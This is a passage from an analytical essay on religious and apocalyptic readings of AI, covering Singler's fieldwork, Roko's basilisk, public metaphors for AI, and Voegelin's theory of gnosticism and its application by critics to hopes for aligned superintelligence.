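Singler studied people who held such views, whereas Geraci had mostly read their books. Geraci and Robinson present her fieldwork alongside Ali's article on race in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*. She calls her approach an anthropology of anxiety, which records what people fear, what forms the fear takes and which stories influence it.

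Singler's hopeful case was a two-day conference at a British university, organised by a philosophical society that undergraduates had founded. The society's Facebook group had 681 members, but Singler put the society's active membership at closer to 60. Most attendees were young white men studying philosophy or a science, and men outnumbered women by about four to one. Singler took part in the discussions, joined the group for newcomers and kept the speakers anonymous.

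The founder opened by asking what the good is and what we should do with the new technologies. A speaker whom Singler calls E answered that there is a strong ethical duty to phase out suffering. E said that evolution had left people greedy and discontented, and that technology could reset their moods so that they were happier from birth. Audience members brought up *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's 1932 novel about a society that drugs its lower classes into contentment. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and go out and explore. The discussion moved on to humans so changed that they were no longer recognisably human, and to a future away from Earth.

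The society's search for one ethical truth to ground all the others sounded to Singler rather like talk of God as the basis of morality. When she said so in the newcomers' group, the others strongly denied it. She suggests that they may have been drawing on religious language without noticing. That is possible, but their denial can't count as evidence for it.

Singler studied despair on LessWrong, the online forum about rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded, where she mostly read without posting. In a 2016 survey of the forum, the average age was 28, and 84.2 percent of those who answered the question on religion held no religious views, but only 29.9 percent came from families without religion. Most respondents had therefore grown up around some kind of belief, which is consistent with the inheritance Geraci proposes but does not show that it took place.

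Her main example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that a forum member called Roko posted in 2010. Roko imagined a superintelligence whose goal is to end suffering. The sooner it exists, the more people it can help, so it has a reason to frighten people into building it quickly. It might therefore punish anyone who knew it was possible and did not help. It could even recreate the dead as simulations and torment them. The thought experiment is named after a mythical creature whose look was deadly because, according to the argument, merely knowing about the AI puts a person in danger.

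The argument is obviously flawed because punishing people once the machine exists cannot make it arrive any earlier, so Roko needed an unusual theory of why it would punish them. Yudkowsky nevertheless banned the topic and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban helped make the post famous. Members themselves noticed the resemblance to religion. Some said they had met the idea as children in Sunday school, and others compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward should outweigh any worldly loss.

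The basilisk matters to the apocalyptic reading because it supplies the last judgment missing from Moravec's story. The scenario includes a powerful, well-meaning being, a duty to serve it, and a hell for those who knew and did nothing. It also shows how the hope for a benevolent superintelligence can turn frightening even when the machine has the goals its makers intended, at least if they equated goodness with the greatest total benefit.

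Singler concludes that hope and despair both rest on anxiety. The speakers at the conference wanted a better future because the suffering and death in the present troubled them. People on the forum feared the future itself. She traces that fear to "mind out of place", the unease people feel when they perceive a mind where they don't expect one. In both cases anxiety led to calls for action. E told the young academics to do more than write journal articles, and Yudkowsky worked on making AI friendly.

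Singler's conclusion is accurate as a description, but it is partly true by definition, because nearly every hope for improvement begins with something that troubles people. The doctors who eradicated smallpox, for example, were presumably anxious about it. To show that anxiety is distinctive of beliefs about AI, Singler would need a comparison group of people with ordinary hopes.

Singler's sample also limits her conclusions. Participant observation at a conference of about 60 people can show that some transhumanists talk this way and is good at capturing how they do it, but it can't show how many others do. LessWrong is much larger, but the evidence of despair there comes mostly from the reaction to one post, and nobody counted how many readers were frightened and how many were not. The hopeful case also isn't about aligned AI, since E wanted to redesign human moods with a mixture of technologies.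 The people who hoped for an aligned superintelligence were on LessWrong, which Singler chose as her case of despair, and many of them felt both hope and fear.

### A goal that keeps receding

In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) offer a different reason to call AI millenarian. Its ultimate goal, a machine with general intelligence equal to a human's, "always seems to be in the future". They compare this with groups that predicted the second coming of Christ in times of social stress and promised a solution from outside. They think AI will probably neither save us nor destroy us.

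Past forecasts give them some support. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000. Bostrom observed in 2014 that forecasts since the 1940s had tended to put human-level AI about twenty years after they were made.

A goal can recede in two ways, however. The date may slip because nobody has managed the task, or people may manage it and then decide that it never required real intelligence, so the goal moves while the machines keep improving. Singler's own fieldwork records one prediction that came true on time. During the conference, the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, and one speaker was pleased to have won a bet with another academic about when this would happen.

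The January 2021 version of Crockford's entry for CDAMM contains another. In it, Crockford reports the view of François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, that a program built to play Go can do nothing else, and writes that AI had failed to reproduce abilities such as talking. Within a few years, single models could hold a conversation, write software and answer questions in most academic subjects. By late 2026, AI had also proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, and it often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

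This progress counts against the idea that the goal stays at the same distance. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) held that none of the phenomena needed for a dangerous superintelligence had appeared, but that is no longer a reasonable summary. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, which is at least the beginning of the loop that Good described. Whether the loop will run away is still open.

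Singler and Watts's claim that the goal keeps receding is stronger if the goal is a good world rather than a capable machine. AI has not ended poverty or most disease, and researchers still cannot reliably give a model the goals they intend. The good world is also the part of the hope that resembles a millennium.

A goal can recede for decades without being millenarian. Fusion power has been a few decades away for most of a century, and few people regard its engineers as a sect. The Millerites, by contrast, fixed on a date, and it passed. Some AI forecasts also include dates. In 1993 Vinge predicted a greater-than-human intelligence by 2030 at the latest, and Kurzweil puts the singularity at about 2045. Neither date has arrived yet. A better test of the comparison would be whether believers lower their confidence or reinterpret the prophecy when a date fails.

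Money could be a simpler explanation for some of the forecasts. Geraci told his interviewer that the fantasy wasn't making much money twenty years ago, but that now there is "a financial incentive" for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to say that general AI is near. That incentive doesn't explain the forecasts of Good or Vinge, who had little to sell.

### Counts of religious language about AI

Several researchers have looked for religious ideas about AI among the wider public. Singler searched for every tweet containing the phrase "blessed by the algorithm" from September 2014 to October 2019 and found 181. Interest peaked in March 2018, after a Twitter executive quoted a Lyft driver who had credited a good day to the software that assigns jobs.

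Singler sorted the tweets by hand into seven types. Among those she placed in only one type, 54 expressed a general sense of good fortune, 33 were about jobs like the driver's, 31 were about the success of something the user had posted, and 19 were about recommendations. Another 15 added specifically religious elements, such as altars or prayers. So did 11 of the tweets she placed in two types, bringing the total to 26, or about one in seven. She found only seven tweets in which someone felt "cursed" by the algorithm.

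She acknowledges that the phrase is rare and that many users were joking, but she argues that jokes and metaphors can still shape how people think. Giulia Evolvi (2023), in *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, takes the article to support the larger claim that such language disproves disenchantment, the theory that modern people no longer explain their world through magic or gods. The article's 181 tweets are weak evidence for so broad a claim, because a driver can thank the algorithm without holding any religious belief about it, just as an atheist can say "bless you" after a sneeze.

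The tweets also describe a very different power from an aligned superintelligence. Users treated the algorithm's favour as a matter of luck, money, virtue or prayer, whereas people who work on alignment want a machine whose goodwill is dependable because someone built it that way.

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, have far better evidence about the general public. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they asked nearly 13,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like", and kept 11,790 valid answers. The question didn't mention religion, so any religious answer was the respondent's own idea. "God" was one of the 20 main groups of metaphors, alongside groups such as "brain" and "thief", and it was among the strongest predictors of whether someone trusted AI and wanted to use it. The groups, together with measures of how warm, competent and human-like the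 metaphors made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in trust. The study doesn't show whether seeing AI as a god makes people trust it or trusting it makes them compare it to a god.

Cheres, Groza and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts and Prayers*, gathered 2,051 posts and comments from six Reddit forums, used a language model to extract 7,857 religious or spiritual statements, and grouped these into 29 families of related ideas. Some users wanted to escape death by uploading, and others imagined a benevolent superintelligence that would abolish scarcity, work and suffering. Geraci's critics and followers discuss both hopes. One user joked about staying polite to the AI so that it would spare them when the revolution came, an idea close to the basilisk.

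These numbers show how varied the religious talk is, but not how common it is. The researchers searched for phrases such as "AI god", "worship AI" and "upload my mind", then told the model to pick out the religious points. They write that the religious framing arose organically from the discussions, but searching for phrases like "worship AI" favours discussions that already have that framing. Another search phrase, "Singularity is near", will also find people discussing Kurzweil's book.

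Chatbots now produce this imagery too. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) examines two long conversations that Shanahan held with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, one about the end times. The model wrote in the voice of Maitreya, the future Buddha, and announced a paradise on Earth. Shanahan had steered it towards such themes, so the conversation doesn't show what it would write unprompted. Shanahan and Singler trace the images to scriptures, new religious movements, science fiction and online communities. Because the model learned from human writing, the result suggests that material for an AI apocalypse is widely available in that writing, some of it from outside the Jewish and Christian traditions that Geraci emphasised.

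Religion seems to matter less in arguments about the danger of AI than in the scholarship. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks such arguments into chains of reasoning and counts the speakers who use each one. Six speakers argued that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety, while only one compared talk of doom to a new religion.

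## Eric Voegelin on gnosticism and the eschaton

Geraci and the scholars who followed him compare modern hopes with ancient apocalypses, in which God brings about the new world. Eric Voegelin was more interested in people who try to bring it about themselves. He called them gnostics, after a different set of ancient religious groups.

Voegelin was born in Germany and taught in Vienna until 1938, when he fled the Nazis and settled in the United States. He wanted to understand how Christian Europe had produced Nazism and Soviet communism, and he thought political science, which dealt with states and constitutions, had no concepts for such movements. In *The New Science of Politics* (1952), based on lectures he gave in Chicago, he argued that the essence of the modern age was the growth of gnosticism. *Science, Politics, and Gnosticism* (1959) is a shorter and angrier statement of the theory.

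### Hans Jonas's picture of ancient gnosticism

Voegelin took his idea of the ancient gnostics mainly from Hans Jonas, a German philosopher who published the first volume of a study of them in 1934. Eugene Webb summarises Jonas's view of what the gnostics believed in *Voegelin's "Gnosticism" Reconsidered*.

In gnostic teaching, the true God is entirely foreign to the universe and neither made it nor governs it. Lower powers made it. Jonas calls them Archons, or the Demiurge if there is only one. They do not know the true God, and they run the world as a prison in which each of them guards a section. Human beings contain a divine spark, the *pneuma* or spirit, which does not belong in the world. The Archons made the human body, and even the soul, to keep the spark locked in, and the moral law is another of their devices. A person escapes through *gnosis*, the Greek word for knowledge. This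 knowledge is a revelation about God and one's own origin that changes the person who receives it, and it has little to do with learning or reasoning.

Voegelin found the gnostics' misery easy to understand. In passages reprinted in VoegelinView's *Gnosticism*, he describes the conquests, deportations and enslavements that left people in the ancient Near East with no control over their lives. One gnostic text includes the question, "Who has cast me into the suffering of this world?" Voegelin thought the central gnostic experience was of having strayed into an alien place and needing to find the way home.

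The gnostics Jonas describes thought the world was bad because of who made it, so they had no programme for reforming it and saw leaving it as the only sensible response.

Jonas admitted that his method involved "a certain circularity". He had sensed a single spirit behind scattered fragments and then used that sense to decide how the fragments fitted together. Voegelin relied on the result as established scholarship.

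### Joachim of Fiore and the four symbols

Voegelin begins his history of the modern world with a problem that the Book of Revelation left to the church. If Christ was about to reign on earth for a thousand years, the church was only a temporary body awaiting his return. Augustine, a North African bishop writing in the early fifth century, dismissed the literal thousand years as "ridiculous fables". He held that the thousand years were the present age, in which Christ already reigns through the church, and that the eternal kingdom would follow the Last Judgment. Until then, empires would rise and fall in a world that was growing old, and ordinary political history had no goal.

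Voegelin admired this settlement because it denied every government the power to save anybody. In his account, the monk Joachim of Fiore broke it by dividing history into three ages, one for each person of the Trinity. The age of the Father belonged to the layman and was led by Abraham, and the age of the Son belonged to the priest and was led by Christ. The age of the Spirit would belong to the monk, and its leader would appear by 1260. Each age was spiritually richer than the one before, so history on earth now had a direction.

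Voegelin claims that modern political movements still understand themselves through four symbols that Joachim put together:

- **The third realm.** History has three ages, and the third is the last. Voegelin finds the pattern in the division of history into ancient, medieval and modern, in Auguste Comte's theological, metaphysical and scientific stages, in Marx's sequence of primitive communism, class society and final communism, and in Hitler's Third Reich.
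- **The leader.** Someone opens the new age. Some Franciscans soon decided that Francis of Assisi had fulfilled Joachim's prophecy.
- **The prophet.** Someone understands the whole course of history and announces what comes next. In later centuries this is usually an intellectual.
- **The brotherhood of autonomous persons.** In the third age people receive the Spirit directly, so they no longer need sacraments or a church. Marx expected the state to wither away in much the same manner.

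The fourth parallel is the strongest, because a community so perfect that it needs no institutions is an unusual idea, and it is reasonable to ask where Marx got it. The first parallel is much weaker, because any story with a beginning, a middle and an end has three parts. Voegelin himself cites Filofei of Pskov, a Russian cleric who told his ruler that two Romes had fallen, that Moscow was the third and that there would be no fourth. Voegelin treats this as a separate branch with roots in Byzantium, which suggests that people can arrive at the idea of a final third age without Joachim's influence.

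Voegelin's account of Joachim also relied on secondary literature and departed from the sources, according to a scholarly article quoted in P2P Foundation's *Eric Voegelin on Gnosticism as the Source of Modernity*. Most of the editing of Joachim's main writings began only after Voegelin died in 1985.

Joachim still expected God to bring about the third age through a new descent of the Spirit. Voegelin thinks later writers gradually removed God's role. By the eighteenth century, they saw progress as happening wholly within the world. Voegelin calls this second phase "secularization".

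### Why Voegelin calls it a fallacy

Voegelin's phrase "immanentize the eschaton" means to move the eschaton into earthly history. He thought this was dangerous and also a plain mistake in reasoning. His argument uses the Greek word *eidos*, meaning the form or nature that makes a thing what it is.

1. People can know the nature of something only if they can experience it.
2. History as a whole runs on into the future, which nobody has experienced.
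3. So nobody can know the nature or meaning of history as a whole.
4. Christians who hope for fulfilment beyond history do not claim to know this. They hold their hope by faith, and its object is not a thing in the world.
5. A thinker who puts the fulfilment inside history takes that symbol of faith and treats it as a fact about the world. The thinker now claims the knowledge that step 3 rules out.

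A naturalist can say what a caterpillar will turn into because people have watched many caterpillars, but nobody has watched a human history run to its end.

This is a good argument against anyone who claims to know the last stage of history, as Marx and Comte did. It is much weaker against a limited forecast. Someone who predicts that a vaccine will wipe out a disease within thirty years relies on knowledge of vaccines and needs no view about the meaning of history. The argument also doesn't apply to those who say that a far better world is possible and worth attempting, as long as they don't claim that history is bound to produce it.

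Voegelin broke his own rule by making a claim about the shape of history. In *The Concept of Gnosticism and the Analysis of Spiritual Disorder*, published in VoegelinView, Michael Franz, a political scientist who admires Voegelin, quotes a passage from the 1952 book describing a "giant cycle" of civilisation that rose towards the appearance of Christ and has been descending through modern gnosticism. Voegelin also expected a worldwide reaction against gnosticism, probably sooner than most people would think, though he refused to guess what form it would take.

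In the text that VoegelinView reprints, Voegelin distinguishes three forms of the mistake. He describes a Christian life as having a movement, the pilgrim's progress towards holiness, and a goal, the vision of God. The forms differ in whether a thinker recasts the movement, the goal or both in worldly terms.

The progressive form keeps the idea of movement toward a goal but leaves the goal vague. Voegelin's examples are Diderot and D'Alembert, who edited the eighteenth-century French *Encyclopédie*. They chose some things they considered good and took progress to mean more of them.

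The utopian form keeps the goal but is vague about how to reach it. Thomas More's *Utopia* is a mild case, because More knew why his perfect island could not exist. Voegelin also counts the hopes of abolishing war, unequal property, fear, and want as utopian.

The revolutionary form has both a perfect final state and a method for reaching it that involves changing human nature. Marxism is the main example.

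The charge of fallacy fits the revolutionary form best and the progressive form worst. Someone who wants more schools and better drains but has no final state in mind is not placing an eschaton within history. In places Voegelin objects that such a person is shallow or complacent, but that is a different complaint from the one about the meaning of history.

### The uncertainty of faith

Voegelin thought the error was too elementary for stupidity or dishonesty to explain why it had lasted seven hundred years. He asked what people gained by making it, and concluded that they gained certainty about the meaning of history and their own place in it.

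Voegelin thought Christianity offered no certainty beyond faith itself. The Letter to the Hebrews calls faith the substance of things hoped for and the proof of things unseen, which he took to mean that only faith supports the hope. Pagans had lived in a "world full of gods" and met the divine in rivers and harvests. Christians were connected to God by faith alone, and he thought most people were not strong enough to sustain that connection without help.

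As the church grew, it took in more people who lacked the stamina for what Voegelin calls "the heroic adventure of the soul". By the twelfth and thirteenth centuries it included nearly everybody in western Europe, and many were ready for a doctrine that promised greater certainty.

The theory explains why such movements would appear when the church was strong. But Voegelin has very little evidence about what the people who joined them were thinking, and some of what he quotes suggests a simpler motive. *A Glimpse of Sion's Glory*, a Puritan pamphlet of 1641, says that the saints are now "the poorest and meanest of all" and that the world will soon be theirs. Voegelin himself remarks on how candidly the pamphleteer supplies the motive. Poor people may have joined because they wanted the world they were promised, whether or not they found faith difficult.

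### The ban on questions

In *Science, Politics, and Gnosticism*, Voegelin also accuses the builders of modern systems of bad faith. He thinks they know which question would bring their system down and forbid people to ask it.

Voegelin's main example is a manuscript by the young Marx, who held that human beings create themselves through history and owe their existence to nobody else. Marx imagines an opponent who keeps asking where the first human being and nature as a whole came from. He answers that the question is an abstraction and that the opponent should give up both. He adds that for "socialist man" such a question has become "a practical impossibility". Voegelin concludes that Marx was "an intellectual swindler".

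Voegelin finds a ban on questions in Comte, who dismissed questions about the nature and destiny of man as idle, and in Hegel, who thought he could justify the premises of his system by presenting the system. He argues that each system-builder also leaves out whatever part of reality would undermine the system. Thomas More left pride out of human nature, Hobbes left out the highest good, and Hegel left out the fact that nobody knows how history ends. Voegelin connects the ban on questions with Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, who said after the war that the thought of disobeying the order for mass murder could not have occurred to an SS leader.

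Asking whether a movement lets people examine its premises is useful, and it does not depend on any claim about ancient religion. But Voegelin reads Marx more harshly than the text requires. Philosophers often dismiss a question as confused, as anyone would if asked what lies north of the North Pole. Marx argues that the questioner has to imagine that nobody exists while existing to ask the question. This is a poor argument, since people can easily conceive that there might never have been any people, but giving a bad argument for dropping a question is different from banning it. The comparison with Höss is worse, because refusing to think about an order to kill has almost nothing in common with impatience about metaphysics.

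### The six traits

Voegelin defines the gnostic attitude most fully in the essay *Ersatz Religion*, where he lists six characteristics that he says belong together. The essay is the second part of the English edition of the 1959 book, and *Political heresy* (2023), a blog post, reproduces the whole list.

1. The gnostic is dissatisfied with his situation.
2. He believes that the drawbacks of the situation come from the world's being "intrinsically poorly organized".
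3. He believes that salvation from the evil of the world is possible.
4. He believes that the order of being will have to change in a historical process, so that a good world evolves out of a wretched one.
5. He believes that human action can bring about this change, and hence that people can achieve salvation by their own effort.
6. He seeks the method of altering being. This knowledge, or gnosis, is his central concern, and he is ready to come forward as a prophet who proclaims it to mankind.

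Voegelin uses "order of being" to mean the basic structure of reality, including human nature and its dependence on a source beyond the world. He says that nobody can change this structure.

Voegelin concedes that the first trait applies to practically everyone. The second excludes people who think that the order of the world is good and that human beings fall short of it. The fourth excludes the traditional Christian view that the world will stay as it is throughout history and that people find fulfilment through grace in death. He calls the fifth the gnostic trait in the narrower sense. In his account, for instance, the Puritan revolutionaries of the 1640s gave an army the job of binding Satan, which Revelation leaves to an angel.

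Two of Voegelin's most important cases do not have all the traits he lists. The ancient gnostics, as Jonas described them, lack the fourth, because they expected nothing from history and wanted to escape the world. Webb points out that the first three traits fit Jonas's picture but the emphasis on saving the world through human action does not. Joachim has the fourth trait but lacks the fifth, at least in any clear form, since he was waiting for the Holy Spirit.

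The list of six traits also fits some of the movements Voegelin calls gnostic far better than others. He names progressivism, positivism, Marxism, psychoanalysis, communism, fascism and national socialism. Marxism has all six traits. Psychoanalysis offers little in the way of salvation, since Freud told his patients that he hoped to turn their hysterical misery into common unhappiness. The theologian Thomas Altizer complained that Voegelin "finds everything to be Gnostic", and Webb, who quotes the remark, considers it exaggerated but partly justified.

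### Buckley and the slogan

Most people who know anything of Voegelin's argument know it from a joking slogan, "Don't immanentize the eschaton!" William F. Buckley, founder of the conservative magazine *National Review*, adapted it from Voegelin's phrase, and Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative youth organisation, took it up in the 1960s. A speaker at the Philadelphia Society recalled the version "Don't let them immanentize the Eschaton!" and suggested that some of the audience might still own the campaign buttons and sweatshirts.

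Voegelin believed that people could not do what the slogan warns against, and that the damage came from trying. For young American conservatives, the slogan's "them" tended to mean liberals with government programmes as well as communists.

Webb notes that Voegelin himself distrusted parties of the left and the right. One of the few political figures he admired without reservation was John R. Commons, an economist who favoured a minimum wage, trade unions and the redistribution of wealth. Voegelin evidently did not think that every reform was an attempt at salvation. But he had put the abolition of want on his list of utopian ideals, so his conservative readers had some basis for linking reform with salvation.

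By 1971 Voegelin was growing tired of questions about gnosticism. In VoegelinView's *Gnosticism and Modernity*, the historian Stephen McKnight quotes a recorded lecture in which Voegelin complained that people asked him every day whether, for instance, the Russian government was gnostic, and said that "of course things are not that simple."

### Michael Williams on the ancient gnostics

Michael Williams, a historian of religion, argued in *Rethinking "Gnosticism"* (1996) that scholars should give up "gnosticism" as a category for the ancient groups. Webb uses Williams's findings to make the most damaging historical objection to Voegelin.

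The word "gnosticism" seems to date from the eighteenth century, and antiquity had no single word for the people whom modern scholars call gnostics. They called themselves Christians, the seed, the elect or the race of Seth, among other things. Williams found no writer among them who applied the Greek word *gnostikos* to himself. Clement of Alexandria, who did use the word regularly, meant an ideal Christian, something like a Christian intellectual.

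Opponents grouped together the people now called gnostics. Around 180 AD Irenaeus, bishop of Lyons, compiled a catalogue of people he considered heretics. Williams argues that all they had in common was that Irenaeus thought they were wrong. Later scholars treated the catalogue as a description of a religion and tried to identify its essence.

For centuries there was little else to go on. Then in 1945 a collection of ancient manuscripts turned up at Nag Hammadi in Egypt, with many texts of the kind that Irenaeus had attacked. Most scholars had to wait until the 1970s for translations. The texts disagree on nearly every point in Jonas's picture:

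- **The creator.** Some describe a creator who was evil from the start. In others he began well and rebelled, or he is good, or he becomes good.
- **The world.** Some are hostile to it. Others give it a proper place in a larger scheme, and in some even the fall of the lower powers belongs to God's plan.
- **The body.** Some treat it as an enemy, and others speak well of it.
- **Salvation.** Some mention a spiritual race, but there is no solid evidence that membership was fixed at birth, and a few texts suggest that anyone could join.

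Williams proposed the label "biblical demiurgical" for myths that draw on the Bible and in which beings below the highest God help shape the world. The label leaves open whether the world is bad, but Voegelin needed to assume that it is.

Webb argues that Voegelin was mainly trying to understand modern movements, for which the evidence is far better, and that a wrong account of the second century does not make an account of Marx wrong. But Voegelin rested part of his case on the ancient evidence. In the preface to the 1968 American edition, he wrote that the more people learned about ancient gnosis, the more certain it became that the modern movements were variants of it. Scholars have since learned much more about ancient gnosis, and the connection has become less certain.

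### The line of descent

In 1952 Voegelin claimed a continuous history from the ancient gnostics to modern politics. As Franz reconstructs it, Marx admired Thomas Müntzer, a radical preacher of the Reformation, who followed Joachim, who knew ancient gnostic writings. Webb accepts that Joachim's third age had an enormous influence on later imaginations. The link from the ancient gnostics to Joachim is less well supported. Voegelin told his Chicago audience that the lecture left no room to trace how gnosis reached the Middle Ages, and Webb says Voegelin had no concrete evidence for it. If Williams is right, the ancient gnostics also had no single teaching to hand down.

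Jonas's gnostics wanted to leave the world, while Voegelin's want to perfect it, so even if a complete chain of transmission connected them, the message would have had to be reversed along the way. Jonas told Webb in 1987 that Voegelin had not understood his conception of gnosticism. Jonas himself saw its modern counterpart in nihilism, in which he included Sartre's existentialism, rather than in any movement for improving the world.

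In the 1970s, Voegelin worked out an account of what ancient and modern gnostics have in common. He argued that human beings live under strain between the world and a divine reality that they can sense but never possess. Ancient gnostics tried to end the strain by escaping from the world into the beyond, and modern ones try to end it by turning the beyond into this world. *Gnosis in Eric Voegelin's Philosophy* shows that he held to this parallel until his last book. The parallel is real but very general. Both groups are dissatisfied with the world, but that seems too little to show that those who want to escape it and those who want to change it have the same condition.

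McKnight suggests the Hermetic writings as a better ancestor. These were religious texts that Renaissance scholars believed to be older than they were. Marsilio Ficino, who led the Platonic academy in Florence in the fifteenth century, set Plato aside to translate them first. In their creation story, the world is beautiful, and nature and the first human fall in love. The heavenly powers teach him how the cosmos works, and with such knowledge people can master nature and perfect society. These ideas are far closer to the last three traits than anything in Jonas.

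In his 1971 lecture, Voegelin said of the Renaissance revival of a divine cosmos, "All modern immanentist speculation originates here." This is hard to reconcile with his earlier account, which starts with Joachim three centuries before. It is even harder to reconcile with his statement in the same lecture that nothing in *The New Science of Politics* needed retracting.

In the 1970s, Voegelin both defended and qualified his use of the term "gnosticism". In 1973 he said that applying the category to modern ideology "of course, stands". In 1976 he wrote that gnosticism was only one component of modernity, alongside apocalyptic thought, Neoplatonism, hermeticism, alchemy and magic. Webb reports that at a 1978 conference at Vanderbilt University, Voegelin said he would probably not use the term if he were starting over. He seems to have kept his diagnosis but become less confident that "gnosticism"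 was the right name for it.

Franz thinks Voegelin's followers should drop the word "gnosticism", which Voegelin himself stopped short of doing. By 1974, Franz argues, Voegelin no longer needed to show a line of descent from ancient gnostics to modern ones, because he had come to see the gnostic attitude as a rebellion that can arise in anybody who finds the human condition hard to bear, even without any influence from earlier gnostics. This removes the historical difficulty but creates other problems. If the attitude can appear in any century, it can't be what distinguishes the modern age, and Voegelin himself was soon asking "what exactly was modern about modernity?" The theory also becomes a claim about psychology, for which his evidence was always thin.

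Other critics rejected more than the word "gnosticism". Hans Kelsen, the jurist who had supervised Voegelin's doctorate, attacked the whole theory in the 1950s, and the philosopher Hans Blumenberg later offered a rival history of the idea of progress.

### Christians who say the eschaton has already begun

A theological objection comes from Voegelin's own side. He writes as though Christianity keeps the eschaton outside history, but many Christians believe that God already brought it into history, or "immanentized" it, through Christ. In Matthew's gospel Jesus tells his critics that the kingdom of God "has come upon you". Paul calls the risen Christ the first fruits of the dead, meaning that the general resurrection expected at the end has already started with one man. The British biblical scholar C. H. Dodd named this view "realized eschatology", and many theologians now prefer to say that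 the kingdom is already here but not yet complete.

Voegelin could draw a reply from Augustine, who placed Christ's thousand-year reign in the present church. Voegelin calls that church "the flash of eternity into time". He can therefore accept that the eschaton is present in history, as long as God put it there and people do not expect to complete it before the end.

The reply works, but it means that the fault must lie in the claim that human beings can complete the work, not in immanence alone. That makes some intermediate cases hard to judge. Nineteenth-century Protestants who campaigned against slavery often believed that they were taking part, with God's help, in building his kingdom on earth. They had the fourth trait and much of the fifth, but it is unclear whether Voegelin's theory condemns them. If it did, most people would think less of the theory.

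### The six traits without the word "gnostic"

The six traits would still describe a recognisable outlook if everyone stopped saying "gnostic", and none of them depends on the Archons, Nag Hammadi or what Joachim had read. A critic could check a text for signs that its author has them. Some would be easy to identify, such as the belief that human effort can bring about the great change.

The second and fourth items on Voegelin's list are difficult because they depend on what belongs to the order of being. Aristotle thought that some people were slaves by nature. An abolitionist in his Athens would have seemed to be attacking the structure of the world, but slavery turned out to be something people could end. Smallpox also once seemed an unavoidable part of human life. If the order of being includes every hardship people have not yet removed, a good deal of medicine would count as gnostic.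 If it includes only a few very general conditions, such as being mortal, being capable of evil and not knowing the ultimate meaning of things, the list is much more selective. Marx, who expected a new kind of human being, would still fit it, but most doctors would not.

Voegelin came closest to a usable test in his definition of magic. In a discussion printed with the extracts on VoegelinView, he defines it as an attempt to reach an end that "cannot be realized if one takes into account the structure of reality". His example is jumping out of a window in order to fly. But people do fly, because engineers took the structure of reality into account and built aircraft. Whether a project is magic in this sense therefore depends on its details.

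A person could have all six of Voegelin's gnostic traits and still be right that their plan would work, because the traits describe only what someone hopes for and how. Voegelin would disagree, since he held that the order of being can't change, but that is a separate premise that the list doesn't support.

Voegelin's political warning is also still valid. He feared that people who believe they hold the formula for saving the world will treat anyone in the way as an enemy of salvation. The English Puritans he quotes wanted to suppress "the enemies of godliness for ever", and he saw the same logic in the revolutions of the twentieth century. The danger is real, but the six traits alone do not predict it. Comte's proposed punishment for people who contributed nothing to progress was only that they be forgotten. The killing came from movements that also had armies and police and let no one argue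 with them.

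## Critics who call the hope for aligned AI gnostic

Voegelin died in 1985, three years before Moravec published *Mind Children*, so Voegelin's followers have had to apply his theory to AI themselves. They usually start from a definition shorter than his list of six traits. Joshua Pauling, a Lutheran pastor, uses Michael Franz's definition in VoegelinView's *Voegelin and our Technological Moment*. According to Franz, Voegelin's gnostics believe that special knowledge gives people the power to "escape or eliminate the evils and hardships that afflict our existence".

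Critics often use "gnostic" in the same paragraph for people who want to upload their minds and people who want an aligned superintelligence to cure illnesses. But escaping hardships is different from eliminating them. People who want to upload their minds hope to leave the body and its illnesses behind, while those who want cures may be very fond of the body and hope to rid it of illness.

### Voegelin's followers on Silicon Valley

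Voegelin called Nazism and communism "political religions". In VoegelinView's *Technological Religions*, the sociologist Paul O'Connor argues that people have since moved their hopes for heaven on earth from politics to technology. He thinks the people who run technology companies promise a perfected world and today's political parties don't. The parties mostly fight over blame, with the left recounting past wrongs and the right wanting to return to the 1950s.

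A few groups literally worship AI. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, founded a church called Way of the Future in 2017 to worship a "Godhead" based on AI. It closed in 2021 and reopened in 2023, when Levandowski claimed that several thousand people were interested. Another group, Theta Noir, awaits a machine superorganism called MENA. These groups are small, and O'Connor relies much more on what the industry as a whole promises: limitless abundance, no more need to work, new drugs, a tutor for every child and an AI companion for every lonely person.

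O'Connor collects these promises from many speakers, and added together they do sound like heaven on earth. But a good AI tutor for every child would be an ambitious school policy rather than the end of history, and someone who expects it need not expect AI to end work or loneliness.

O'Connor also explains why computers attract such hopes when earlier machines did not. A bow, a wheelbarrow or a train extends what the body can do, and people did not seek spiritual communion with steam engines. Computers extend memory and reasoning, which people have long associated with the soul and with God, so people can easily start to think of a very capable computer as a god. This is plausible, but it explains awe better than hope, because people who expect a machine to out-think them have just as much reason to fear it, and many do.

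He warns that every attempt to build heaven on earth has ended in "a totalitarian hell", because rulers have to force people to fit the ideal. But rulers need force only if their plan requires people to behave differently, and nobody would have to force a cancer patient to accept a cure. The warning applies much better to Alexander's Gardener, because no one could overrule it if its makers had misunderstood human values.

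Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, makes a similar case against the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari's book *Homo Deus* forecasts that people will use biotechnology and AI to seek immortality, happiness and divinity. Bentz calls this an eschaton inside the world, in the sense Voegelin criticized, but takes most of the argument from Thomas Molnar, a political philosopher who wrote *Utopia, the Perennial Heresy* (1967). In Molnar's account, utopians can never be proved wrong, because they attribute every failure to the unfinished present and place perfection in a future that nobody can inspect.

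Molnar's complaint is a good objection to any forecast that no evidence could count against. It's less clear that Harari is a utopian, since he could predict that people will try to become gods without wanting them to. Bentz writes that Harari "proposes a long-term plan" for humanity to transcend itself, yet also quotes the end of the book, where Harari calls the scenarios "possibilities rather than prophecies" and invites readers who dislike them to prevent them. Harari also says that pursuing bliss, divinity and immortality "might be a big mistake". Bentz takes this as permission to accept casualties along the way, but it reads more naturally as a warning.

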